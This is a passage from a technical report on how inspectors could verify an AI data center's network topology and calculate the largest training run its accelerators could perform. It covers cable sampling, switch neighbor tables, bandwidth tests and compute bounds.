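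They also make two kinds of visual evidence less reliable. The first is the number of switch layers. With 800-gigabit ports, two layers of those switches could join at most 2,048 accelerators, so two layers used to indicate a small cluster, but they can now indicate a very large one. The second is the lack of cables between the switches of different planes, which could lead an inspector to mistake the planes for separate clusters. Every accelerator has a port in every plane, so all the planes belong to one cluster, and the inspector has to add their bandwidths together.

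Google's Virgo fabric, which Siman-Tov and Singh introduced in April 2026, also combines planes with two layers of switches. They report 47 petabits per second of bisection bandwidth for 134,000 chips. Each chip has up to 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 100 for its predecessor. If half the chips each sent 400 gigabits per second to the other half, the total would be only 26.8 petabits per second, so the published figure probably counts both directions. A treaty limit on bisection bandwidth would have to specify whether to count one direction or both, or two parties could report figures that differ by a factor of two for identical networks.

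The scale-up domain has also grown, from eight accelerators in Meta's nodes to 72 in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effect of larger domains on training a model of Llama 3's size. On 16,384 accelerators, allowing tensor parallelism over 32 instead of eight raised utilization from 26% to 38%. On 131,072, the best result came from groups of 64, which raised utilization from 5.5% to 18.5%. Meta reached 41% on 16,384 real accelerators with groups of eight, so the simulation probably overstates the gain, at least at that size. Some gain from larger domains is still plausible, so two sites with the same back-end fabric can have different limits on utilization.

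### Rails

Engineers can also choose which accelerators share a leaf switch. If the accelerators in every node are numbered from 1 to 8, all those with the same number form a rail, and a rail-optimized network connects each rail to its own leaf switches. When developers arrange the training well, traffic between nodes goes mostly between accelerators on the same rail, so most messages cross only one switch and the rest go through the spine.

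An inspector can recognize this layout from the cables of a single node, which run to eight different leaf switches up to 50 meters away. The main alternative puts one leaf switch in the middle of the rack and connects the whole node to it with short copper cables. Patel and Nishball calculate that this would replace 98,304 optical transceivers in their 100,000-accelerator design, but somewhat slow communication when every accelerator has to exchange data with every other.

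Wang and colleagues propose removing the spine. In their rail-only design, when accelerator 1 in one node needs to reach accelerator 2 in another, it passes the message over the fast internal links to accelerator 2 in its own node, which sends it along its rail. NVIDIA's communication library already forwards messages this way when the spine is congested. Wang and colleagues estimate that their design would cut the cost of the network by 38% to 77%. The all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models would take 4.1% to 5.6% longer, but models without experts would not slow down. These figures come from an analytical model, so a working cluster might do worse.

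Even so, a missing spine is not evidence that a site can't train large models. The switches of a rail-only cluster form eight networks with no cable between them. An inspector who considered only those switches and split the cluster between rails 4 and 5 would calculate a bisection bandwidth of zero. The scale-up links inside each node connect the rails, so the calculation has to include them.

### Torus networks and optical switches

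Google's TPUs are instead connected in a three-dimensional torus. Each chip links directly to six neighbors, and the chips at the edge of the block link to those on the opposite edge. Data for a distant chip passes from neighbor to neighbor. This layout suits the ring-shaped all-reduce and needs no packet switches inside the block.

*TPU v4* (2023) explains how Google connected 4,096 chips. Copper cables join 64 chips into a 4 × 4 × 4 cube that fills one rack. Sixteen optical links leave each of the cube's six faces, and these 96 links run to 48 optical circuit switches. These switches use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another without reading the data. Each switch has 128 working ports, two for each of the 64 racks. Software can move the mirrors to join all 64 racks into one torus or divide them into several smaller ones.

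Newer pods are bigger. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, has up to 9,216 chips in 144 cubes, and each chip has six links that each carry 200 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Each chip also has 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second for traffic leaving the pod. A pod of the eighth-generation TPU 8t has 9,600 chips and fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

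Bisection bandwidth understates how capable a torus is. If an Ironwood pod forms a block of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, cutting it in half severs at least 768 links, including those that wrap around. Those links carry 614 terabits per second in each direction. One Llama 3 pod had the same bisection bandwidth with a third as many accelerators, each less than half as fast. The TPU pod is still the more powerful training machine, because its chips send most of their traffic to neighbors and little of it crosses the middle. A limit based only on bisection bandwidth would treat the two pods as equal.

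Optical switches also make cabling weaker evidence. An inspector can still use it to set an upper limit on the size of the torus. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) notes that a light path can connect only fibers that plug into the same switch, so racks with no fiber to the shared switches can't join. But the cabling doesn't show which racks the mirrors currently connect, and an operator who declared two separate halves could rejoin them through software. Shou and colleagues propose putting a small optical switch inside each transceiver, able to change its path in less than a millisecond. An inspector who traced a fiber in such a cluster would learn which connections are possible but not which one is in use.

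### Fast fabrics for serving

A wide, fast fabric is useful for serving as well as training, because replicas that serve mixture-of-experts models also need fast internal links. Google now makes one chip mainly for pretraining and another mainly for serving, and their networks show what Google thinks each purpose needs. The figures in the table come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) and *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat).

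| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pretraining | Serving, sampling and reasoning |
| Pattern of links | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest scale-up domain | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 active |
| Link bandwidth per chip | Twice Ironwood's, about 19.2 terabits per second | 19.2 terabits per second |
| Longest path in a 1,024-chip system | 16 hops | 7 hops |

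The two chips have the same link bandwidth, so an inspector could not tell them apart by measuring bandwidth alone. They differ in how many chips the links join and in what pattern. Boardfly connects eight boards of four chips directly to one another, then joins up to 36 of these groups through optical switches. This shortens the longest path, which matters in serving because any chip may need a result from any other before the model can produce the next token. Si and colleagues describe the same need for low latency on Meta's GPUs. One exchange between experts during serving moves only a few megabytes, and preparing the messages can take longer than sending them.

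Serving can therefore explain full-speed groups of about a thousand accelerators. It less convincingly explains a fabric that gives 50,000 accelerators full bandwidth, but an operator might still want one for reasons other than a single enormous job. Khashab and colleagues note that a uniform network lets the operator place any job anywhere in the hall without slowing its neighbors. Google's own descriptions are mixed. Siman-Tov and Singh present Virgo as suitable for both training and serving, while Vahdat says that Google derived its bandwidth targets from the needs of trillion-parameter training. Google's *Ironwood* announcement presents a chip with 9,216-chip pods as one for the "age of inference", meaning serving models. A fabric of this size is good evidence that its designers had large training runs in mind, but it does little to show what a particular site uses it for.

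An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and clear a site because the vendor markets its chips for serving. Vahdat says both chips can run various workloads. A full TPU 8i pod has half as many accelerators as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, and the pod's accelerators are several years newer. In a hall with fifty such pods, the size of the training run the hall could support would depend largely on the bandwidth between pods, and an operator who only serves models usually needs little of that bandwidth.

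## How can inspectors establish which chips are connected, and how fast?

Nobody appears to have published a protocol for inspecting an AI data center's network, or a trial of such an inspection. The closest experiment is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype for monitoring traffic between two nodes joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. With only one link, the experiment could not show whether an inspector would find every link in a hall with tens of thousands.

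Engineers check the wiring of the clusters they build, because one cable in the wrong port can slow a whole training job. Inspectors could adapt the engineers' methods in five steps: obtain the operator's map of the network, count the hardware, trace a sample of the cables, read the switches' settings, and send test traffic. This sequence is an inference from network engineering, not an established procedure. Vendors made the engineers' tools to help owners find their own mistakes, so the tools might work less well at a site whose owner wanted to hide something.

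### The declared map

A network map lists every device and every cable between devices, and many operators already have one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes GPU networking topology among the records that cloud providers already collect for commercial reasons, although this does not cover companies that run chips on their own premises.

The declaration could follow a template workbook that NVIDIA publishes for its Cable Validation Tool, a program that compares a cluster's wiring with the plan. One sheet lists the switches, servers and other devices, with the model and rack of each. Another lists the links, with their ports, planes, rails and cable part numbers. A third covers circuits that pass through patch panels, segment by segment.

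The tool also accepts a simpler file that lists the neighbor and speed of each port. In a short sample from NVIDIA, one line shows port 40 of one switch connected to port 62 of another over four lanes of 50 gigabits per second, for a total of 200. An inspector can check such a file for consistency, because a cable between two switches should appear in both switches' lists. In NVIDIA's sample, one of the two cables between the switches appears only once. The omission doesn't matter in an illustration, but an operator would have to explain it in a declared map.

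The map alone shows only what the operator claims. It is more useful if the operator cannot revise it after learning which cables the inspectors want to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a technique called cryptographic escrow, in which a party commits to a complete declaration at the start and reveals parts of it later. For example, the operator could hand over a hash of every entry. A hash is a short code that changes if the entry changes, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the entry.

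The map should include the front-end and management networks, any links that leave the building, and spare equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype measured only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each node. They say a complete monitor would have to cover every physical network card and the management networks.

### Counting the hardware

Next, the inspectors count the network cards, switch ports, transceivers and cables in each rack and note their models. They should record the highest speed the hardware supports, since an operator can set a fast port to run slowly.

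The totals for cables and occupied ports have to agree. For example, a stand-alone group of 1,024 accelerators with 32 leaf switches and 32 spine switches, all with 64 ports per switch, needs 1,024 cables from accelerators to leaf switches and 1,024 from leaf to spine. These 2,048 cables have 4,096 ends, each in a port. If the inspectors count 4,160 occupied ports, the map is probably missing 32 cables. Cables that split into several ends need a correction. The inspectors should also note the empty ports, which should include 1,024 on the spine switches, half the spine total.

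Counting the network hardware gives inspectors an upper limit on bandwidth that the operator can't raise by changing settings. An accelerator with one 400-gigabit card can't send more than 400 gigabits per second through it. To raise the limit, the operator would have to buy and install equipment, which would probably take weeks for a few switches and months for a whole new layer. Spare switches in a storeroom could shorten that to days, so inspectors should check storerooms too.

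Meta's Llama 3 cluster filled 1,536 racks. If a team needed five minutes per rack, ten teams could count a cluster of that size in under two working days.

### Tracing a sample of cables

To trace a cable, an inspector finds both ends and checks that they are in the ports listed on the map. If the fiber passes through a patch panel, a technician can unplug one end while the inspector checks that the link light at the other end goes out. This interrupts any job that uses the link, so the two sides would have to agree on a time.

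Nobody would trace every cable in a large hall. A cluster like Meta's would have had about 50,000 links if they all ran at 400 gigabits per second. Suppose the inspectors choose n of N links at random and k of the N differ from the map. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the k is

1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every link in the sample matches the map. With 50,000 links, of which 50 differ from the map, and a sample of 1,000, the formula gives about 64%. Each of the 50 has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all of them are outside it is roughly 0.98^50, or 36%.

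With the same sample, inspectors would have only an 18% chance of finding a discrepancy if 10 links differed, but they would almost certainly find one if 500 did. To have a 95% chance with 50 wrong links, they would have to trace about 2,900 cables, or make three visits with a fresh sample of 1,000 each time. At five minutes per cable, tracing 1,000 cables takes 83 hours of work, or a little over one working day for ten teams. The formula also assumes that inspectors notice every wrong link they trace. If they noticed only four out of five, their chance of finding a discrepancy with 50 wrong links would fall from 64% to about 55%.

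In a network of 50,000 links, just 50 links at 400 gigabits per second each can together carry 2.5 terabytes per second. If those 50 joined two islands that the operator had declared separate, the islands could exchange gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about half a second. A random sample can therefore show whether the map is broadly accurate, but it is too weak to confirm a gap between islands. To confirm a gap, inspectors should examine every cable that leaves each island, which should be manageable because few cables cross a real gap. Proposals to record all of a cluster's outside traffic, such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), need the same complete check, since a recording device covers only the cables that pass through it.

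The inspectors should also draw part of their sample from the ports in the hall, because a sample drawn only from the map would miss any undeclared cables.

If 50 links were wrong, inspectors who sampled 1,000 would find one discrepancy on average. They would then have to decide whether it was a technician's mistake. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls this the attribution problem and suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches in stages, with more disclosure at each one. For cables, it would make sense to start by assessing the discrepancy's effect. Swapping two cables between neighboring ports of the same switch changes almost nothing, but a cable to a device that isn't on the map could change the ceiling.

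### Reading the switches

Most network devices keep a table of their neighbors. Ethernet devices build it with the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), in which each device sends its name and port number along every cable. Software can collect these tables from the whole hall and compare them with the map, which takes hours at most.

NVIDIA's tool does this for Ethernet, for InfiniBand (another network common in AI clusters) and for switches that run the company's NVOS operating system. It flags cables that lead to the wrong device, to the wrong port on the right device, or to a device not on the map, as well as cables that are not on the map themselves. NVIDIA says a central program on the management network gathers the data, with help from a small program on each switch at large sites. NVIDIA claims the tool's monitoring interface can handle more than 100,000 ports, enough for both ends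 of about 50,000 links.

A verifier could inspect a site's cables before the site opens. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure*, engineers can check the cables in stages during construction, before the InfiniBand network carries any data.

The neighbor tables cover every link that the software can reach, and tracing all of those links by hand would take too long. But the tables come from the operator's own equipment, so inspectors can check them by tracing a random sample of cables. If 1,000 traced cables all match, inspectors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 150 of the 50,000 entries are wrong.

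Inspectors also need to check which devices the results leave out. A summary page in NVIDIA's tool counts the devices it could not reach, those without the reporting program, and those whose reports are late or stale. A clean result from 90% of the switches is not evidence about the other 10%. An "unknown neighbor" warning can mean that the cable leads to a device missing from the map, or that LLDP has failed or is turned off, so someone has to go and look at the port.

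Inspectors should give less weight to summaries made for other purposes. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* asks cloud providers to offer an interface that lists the switches between each node and the core of the network, along with the node's NVLink domain. This list is meant to help scheduling software place jobs on well-connected nodes. A "switch" in the list may be a physical switch or a logical group, so inspectors can't use it to count equipment.

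The settings also show which devices the operator currently allows to communicate. On Ethernet, operators can assign ports to virtual local area networks (VLANs), and a switch passes traffic directly only between ports in the same VLAN. On InfiniBand, two devices can communicate only if their partition keys match. In a rack with NVLink, software can divide the accelerators into partitions that exchange no NVLink traffic. An operator can undo any of these divisions remotely in seconds or minutes. A hall divided only by such settings therefore has the same maximum training capacity as an undivided hall, unless something prevents the operator from changing them.

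### Testing the links

A correct map of the cables does not show how fast data moves through them. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* describes an experimental procedure for checking nodes against their planned cabling, and states that the procedure "does not verify traffic flows". A link with a damaged cable or a port set to a lower speed would still connect the expected devices.

Inspectors can measure the speed by choosing some nodes at random and asking the operator to run an all-reduce among them on meaningless data. If n nodes each start with a block of size S and the operation takes T seconds, each node sends data at an average rate of about

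2(n − 1)S/(nT)

In a test with 128 nodes and a 10-gigabyte block, each node has to send about 20 gigabytes. A node with eight 400-gigabit cards can send 400 gigabytes per second, so the test should take at least 0.05 seconds. If it took 0.06 seconds, each node would have sent data at about 330 gigabytes per second.

An all-reduce test can fail to reveal oversubscription. When the nodes pass data around a ring, most send only to a neighbor in the same pod, so little traffic crosses between pods. A test on a network like Meta's might come close to full speed despite the 7:1 oversubscription at the top. To measure the bandwidth between two halves of the network, inspectors should pair every node in one half with a node in the other and have all the pairs exchange data at once. On Meta's network, this would reveal the limit of 57 gigabits per second per accelerator between pods.

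A fast result in a speed test establishes a minimum capacity, because data that arrives quickly must have traveled over fast links. A slow result is weaker evidence, since it might come from a faulty cable, poorly tuned software or a setting that the operator can change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitoring software "trivially spoofable" because it ran entirely on equipment that the operator controlled. A speed test has the same weakness, so both sides would need to review its software beforehand.

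Active tests and cable checks each detect things the other misses. An all-reduce uses many links at once and reveals slow ones that look correct on the map, including routes through optical switches that an inspector can't see. It misses any cable that carried no traffic during the test, but inspectors can find such a cable by tracing and counting, even if it leads to a switch without power.

Each test takes seconds or minutes to run, but preparing the nodes and moving other jobs out of the way could take several hours. The operator could change the settings again as soon as the test ended.

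### Ranking the evidence

The table compares the checks for a site with about 50,000 links. The times are rough engineering estimates and assume that no rule bars the operator from changing the network.

| Check | What it establishes | Time needed | How soon the operator could lawfully change the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared map | What the operator claims on a given date | Hours to read, perhaps weeks to prepare | At any time, by filing a new map |
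| Count of hardware | The most bandwidth the installed equipment could provide | One to two days | Weeks or months, or days with spare equipment |
| Traced cables | Where the sampled cables run | One to two days for 1,000 | Minutes per cable |
| Switch settings and neighbor tables | Which links the devices report and which traffic they allow | Hours | Seconds or minutes for settings |
| Active tests | The least speed available between the chosen nodes | Hours, mostly for preparation | Seconds or minutes for settings |

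Missing hardware is the best evidence that a site can't do something. If two islands have no free ports and no switches that could join them, the operator would have to buy equipment, have it delivered and install it, and each step leaves records. Unplugged cables are weaker evidence, because ten technicians could plug in 1,000 of them in about a day. A software setting is weaker still, and an unchecked statement by the operator is the weakest, even if it arrives through an automated interface. The order changes if the claim is that a site can do something, because a successful test at full speed is then stronger evidence than any amount of equipment.

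The ranking affects how much warning an operator should get. Wasil and colleagues mention the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can take place at short notice when a party suspects a violation. If the operator has a day's notice, a hardware count is almost as informative as one made on a surprise visit, but a reading of the switch settings is worth very little.

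### Between visits

Inspectors can use seals and cameras to check whether their findings still hold after the day of the inspection. Wasil and colleagues describe the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on containers of nuclear material. Each seal has a unique identifier, and inspectors check the seal for tampering on later visits. In a data center, inspectors could seal patch panels, empty switch ports and the cabinets that hold spine switches. An intact seal would be evidence that nobody had used that port or opened that cabinet since the previous visit.

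Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, rather than to make it impossible. Cankaya regards seals as a helpful layer but assumes that a determined state could defeat them, and so adds cameras, sensors or vetted guards. Cankaya would continuously monitor who enters a data center and which devices they touch. Aarne similarly proposes tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access, and access controls that outsiders can check.

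Ordinary maintenance would complicate these checks. If one link in a thousand needed repair each week, technicians at a site with 50,000 links would have to break up to 50 seals a week. The operator would need to log each repair so that inspectors could compare the log with the camera footage and retrace the repaired cables.

Inspectors can also get evidence from the people who installed the cables. Baker and colleagues favor staff interviews and whistleblower programs partly because they need no new technology, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A second network hidden from inspectors would probably take a whole crew to install.

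Attestation could make readings from switches, including their neighbor tables, more credible. A device that supports it uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a statement about its identity and software, which an outsider can check against the manufacturer's records. Aarne describes the existing technology as a patchwork without common standards and says that agreements can't require it until standards define it precisely. Attestation also covers only devices that respond, so it can't show that no others exist.

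States that distrust each other's chip suppliers might not accept it. Cankaya treats any chip the relying party did not make as untrusted, even after inspection. Harack and colleagues consider a related approach, in which network hardware would send the verifier cryptographic commitments to the data it carries. They think both underlying technologies are fairly mature but say no such system exists yet.

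### Protecting the operator's secrets

A network map could be valuable to a rival even though it contains no model weights or training data. It would show how many accelerators the operator has, which suppliers it uses and perhaps how its developers divide a model among chips. It would also help an attacker choose which switches to disable. NVIDIA's template has fields for the devices' network addresses and login credentials, which an operator would have to remove before sharing the map.

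Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and consider it the main political obstacle to some agreements. Chemical plant inspectors deal with a similar problem through managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as it answers their question another way. Wasil and colleagues likewise suggest giving data center inspectors enough access to check for forbidden training but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

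Managed access could keep the full network map on site. Cankaya proposes keeping all confidential data there, even if encrypted, and letting the verifier take away only hashes and results in a format agreed beforehand. Inspectors could compare the map with the hall on a computer that stays in the building, then leave with the number of links checked, the number of mismatches, the size of the largest group with full-speed links, and the bandwidth between groups. Physical screens could cover everything in a rack except its ports and cables.

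Escrow would let the operator disclose even less. If it had committed to a separate hash for each of 50,000 links, it could reveal only the 1,000 entries in the sample, or 2% of the map. The operator would need to add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could guess likely entries and test them against the hashes. Inspectors would still need totals for each layer of switches to calculate a ceiling. To confirm a gap between islands, they would also need to see every cable at the boundary, so an operator claiming a gap would have to reveal more about it than about the rest of the network.

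Inspectors are a risk to the operator because they could remember sensitive information and disclose it later. Cankaya suggests that operators insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centers on the same sites as advanced weapons or the factories that make them, because a state might otherwise have to refuse a network inspection to protect something unrelated to AI.

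## How is the largest possible training job calculated from the findings?

After an inspection, the verifier should know how many accelerators a site has, which of them share full-speed links, and how much bandwidth connects the groups. The verifier can then calculate the largest possible training job from three limits. The accelerators can perform only so many operations in the time available, their memory has to hold the model and its training state, and slow links may leave them idle.

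Suppose inspectors count 16,384 H100s at a site, as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The largest training job the site could finish in 90 days depends on whether the accelerators are all connected by full-speed links or form 16 islands of 1,024, and on how many links join the islands.

### Compute

The compute limit is a multiplication:

compute = accelerators × peak rate × utilization × duration

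Patel and Nishball put the peak of 100,000 H100s at 99 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 9.9 × 10^14 for each accelerator. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds. At 40% utilization, the whole site could perform

16,384 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 = 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The utilization is realistic for a cluster of this size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 H100s, which is 40% of the peak. At that rate, Meta's run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 67 days without interruptions.

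If the site consists of 16 islands with no links between them, the largest single job is one sixteenth as big, about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole site still performs 5.0 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, but they must be split among at least 16 separate jobs.

### Memory

The parameters, gradients and optimizer's records together typically take 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, depending on the number formats. A set of accelerators can hold the model only if

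bytes per parameter × parameters ≤ accelerators × memory of each

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 3.2 to 6.4 terabytes, so it fits on 40 to 80 H100s, plus some more for activations. An island of 1,024 H100s has 82 terabytes, enough for at least 5 trillion parameters. A cautious calculation may need to assume fewer than 8 bytes per parameter, since Patel and Nishball's figure of 10.8 terabytes for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters works out to 6 bytes each.

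Memory will rarely limit the size of the largest possible training job. A common rule of thumb, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also use, is that a developer gets the most from a given amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The computation then grows with the square of the model's size, so a site with four times as many accelerators has four times the memory but can train a model only twice as large in the same period. For one of the islands, the rule gives a model of about 160 billion parameters, which fits on about 32 H100s even at 16 bytes per parameter. Memory is more likely to matter if the model is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more parameters for the same amount of computation, or if the islands are very small. A single node of eight H100s can hold the training state of only 40 to 80 billion parameters.

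### Network

To find out what a few cables between the islands would change, the verifier compares how long the accelerators compute in each training step with how long the islands take to exchange gradients. If the exchange can run entirely in the background, which engineers call full overlap, the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

slowdown = the larger of 1 and (communication time / computation time)

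For example, a model might have 400 billion parameters and train on batches of 16 million tokens, close to what Meta used. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore takes 3.84 × 10^19 operations, which the 16,384 accelerators finish in 5.9 seconds at 40% utilization.

The gradient takes up 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per number. An island that contains several replicas doesn't have to send each one's gradient to the other islands. In the usual procedure for separate islands, which Patel and Nishball describe, the accelerators in each island first add up their gradients over the fast local links. The islands then exchange these sums and distribute the result locally. By the all-reduce formula, each of the 16 islands sends 1.5 terabytes and receives the same amount. To do that in 5.9 seconds, an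 island needs about 2 terabits per second in each direction, or roughly five 400-gigabit links.

Five links is very few for an island this size. If every accelerator has a 400-gigabit network card, a non-blocking network would let the island send 410 terabits per second to the rest of the site. The operator could remove 99.5% of that capacity and the job would still run at almost full speed. Even if all five links from each island run to a central switch, the whole site needs only 80 of these links.

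With 10 gigabits per second per island, each exchange takes 20 minutes and the job runs about 200 times slower, so a 90-day run would take 50 years. Training on one island would be faster, since 16 islands can be at most 16 times as fast as one. With the work divided this way, using all 16 islands is faster than using one only if each has more than about 127 gigabits per second.

Full overlap is a generous assumption, because much of the gradient is ready only toward the end of a step. With no overlap, a step would take the sum of the computation and communication times, which is at most twice the larger one. The assumption can therefore make the ceiling too high by at most a factor of two, which matters little next to a 200-fold slowdown.

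Developers have trained at high utilization across groups of chips with slower links between the groups. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run that reached 46.2% utilization on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, in two pods joined by the ordinary data-center network. This only partly supports the five-link result, because the run used just two pods, each with three times as many chips as an island in the example.

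### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The verifier does not need to know how large the operator's model is. A model with twice as many parameters has a gradient twice as large, but each step also takes twice as long to compute. If R is the number of operations per second that all the joined islands perform together, the bandwidth each of n islands needs for full speed is

2(n − 1)/n × (bytes per number) × R / (6 × tokens per batch)

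in bytes per second. The number of parameters has dropped out.

This holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gradient also covers the experts that a token skips. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for one token, so a model with the same proportions would need 18 times the bandwidth, about 37 terabits per second or 92 links per island. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that mixture-of-experts models were already increasing the traffic between islands. A cheater with too few links could train a dense model instead, though that model would probably need more computation to reach the same quality.

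### How few links would be enough?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that combining several ways of dividing the work usually produces less traffic than using only one. In the example so far, every island holds the complete model. The operator could instead group the islands into four teams of four and split the model across each team, so that each island holds a quarter of the layers.

Each island then exchanges gradients with three other islands for only a quarter of the model, which comes to 0.3 terabytes. It also passes activations and their gradients to the neighboring islands in its team. Llama 3 represents each token as 16,384 numbers, and each team processes 4 million tokens per step, so an island in the middle of the pipeline receives another 0.26 terabytes. The total is 0.56 terabytes instead of 1.5, and two 400-gigabit links per island are enough for full speed.

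The table shows how much all 16 islands could compute together in 90 days with each layout. One island alone could perform 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Bandwidth out of each island | Complete model in every island | Model spread over four islands |
|---|---|---|
| 410 terabits per second (1,024 links) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 terabits per second (5 links) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 400 gigabits per second (1 link) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
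| 100 gigabits per second | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^23 |

Removing most of the links between islands may hardly reduce the largest possible training job. Keeping just one of each island's 1,024 links preserves about half of that maximum. Removing nearly all the bandwidth reduces it only to what one island can do alone. In this example, the links stop being useful below about 45 gigabits per second per island.

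The figures in the right-hand column do not account for any extra time that pipeline stages spend waiting for work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that eliminates this waiting if there are about twice as many microbatches as stages, but it needs roughly twice the memory. An operator might not achieve that in practice, so it is safer to treat the figures as upper limits than as predictions.

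A verifier also has to check whether some of the islands could complete more training computation than all of them together. With one 400-gigabit link per island and a complete copy of the model in each, four islands could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 1.0 × 10^25 for all sixteen. Adding islands increases the total traffic without making the exchange any faster. The largest possible training job at the site is the highest total among all the sets of islands that can hold the model.

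All these figures assume an exchange at every training step. Low-communication training would reduce the necessary bandwidth further.

### Sensitivity to the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The right-hand column gives the bandwidth each of the 16 islands needs to run at full speed if every island holds the complete model.

| Change | Compute, in FLOP | Bandwidth, in terabits per second |
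|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 |
| Utilization of 30% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 |
| Utilization of 50% | 6.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization | 8.8 × 10^25 | 3.5 |
| One byte per number exchanged | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 |
| Four bytes per number exchanged | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 |
| Batches of 4 million tokens | 5.0 × 10^25 | 8.1 |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
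| Duration of 8.6 months | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 |

**Utilization** is fairly well known from published runs. Meta's utilization fell to 38% when it trained on very long texts. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for an earlier Meta model on 2,048 A100s, the generation before the H100. Higher utilization raises both columns because accelerators that compute faster also need their data sooner.

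An agreement would have to define which operations count toward its limit. On the two TPU pods, the chips recalculated activations they had not stored, and counting these repeated operations raises utilization from 46.2% to 57.8%. If the limit includes repeated operations, the formula must use the higher figure.

**Number formats** affect arithmetic and traffic differently. The H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, but Patel and Nishball report utilization of at most 35%, compared with 40% in 16-bit. This raises the ceiling by 75% and increases the need for bandwidth. Using shorter numbers in the exchange reduces traffic without changing the computation. Meta summed its gradients across replicas in four-byte numbers for stability, which would double the traffic in the example.

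**Batch size** has the largest effect on bandwidth in the table. With DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, the example job could run at full speed with just over one link per island. A ceiling in FLOP does not show how much more data the larger batches would require for the same quality. If 16 million tokens were the critical batch size for the example model, batches of 63 million would require about two and a half times as much data as batches of 16 million.

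### How long could a run last?

The three-month training time is a convention, and the largest possible job grows in proportion to the length of the run. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) make little economic sense.

The reason is that a developer who waits can use better chips and methods. Suppose a year's delay makes each day of training g times more productive. A run of T years that has to end on a fixed date then accomplishes an amount proportional to T × g^(−T), which is greatest when

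T = 1/ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. Multiplying the two rates gives g = 4.05, so T = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

A ban on large training runs could weaken this limit. If the ban stopped progress in algorithms but chips kept improving, g would be 1.35 and the best duration would be 3.3 years. In that time, an isolated island of 1,024 H100s could perform 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. A cheat who could not buy new chips would have even less reason to stop. Operators can also save a partly trained model and resume later, so a verifier shouldn't reset its count of training time at each inspection unless there is other evidence that no run was under way.

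### Safe bounds and best estimates

A reasonable estimate of what the site could do in 90 days with good engineers is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the operator could exceed this by using 8-bit arithmetic or training for longer. For a safe upper bound, the verifier has to choose every assumption to allow the largest training job.

With 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilization and a full year, the same 16,384 accelerators could perform 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the best estimate. One island could perform 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has reported 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic on a very large run, so the true maximum is probably somewhat lower. A safe bound for the links also assumes that communication fully overlaps with computation and that the job uses the layout with the least traffic.

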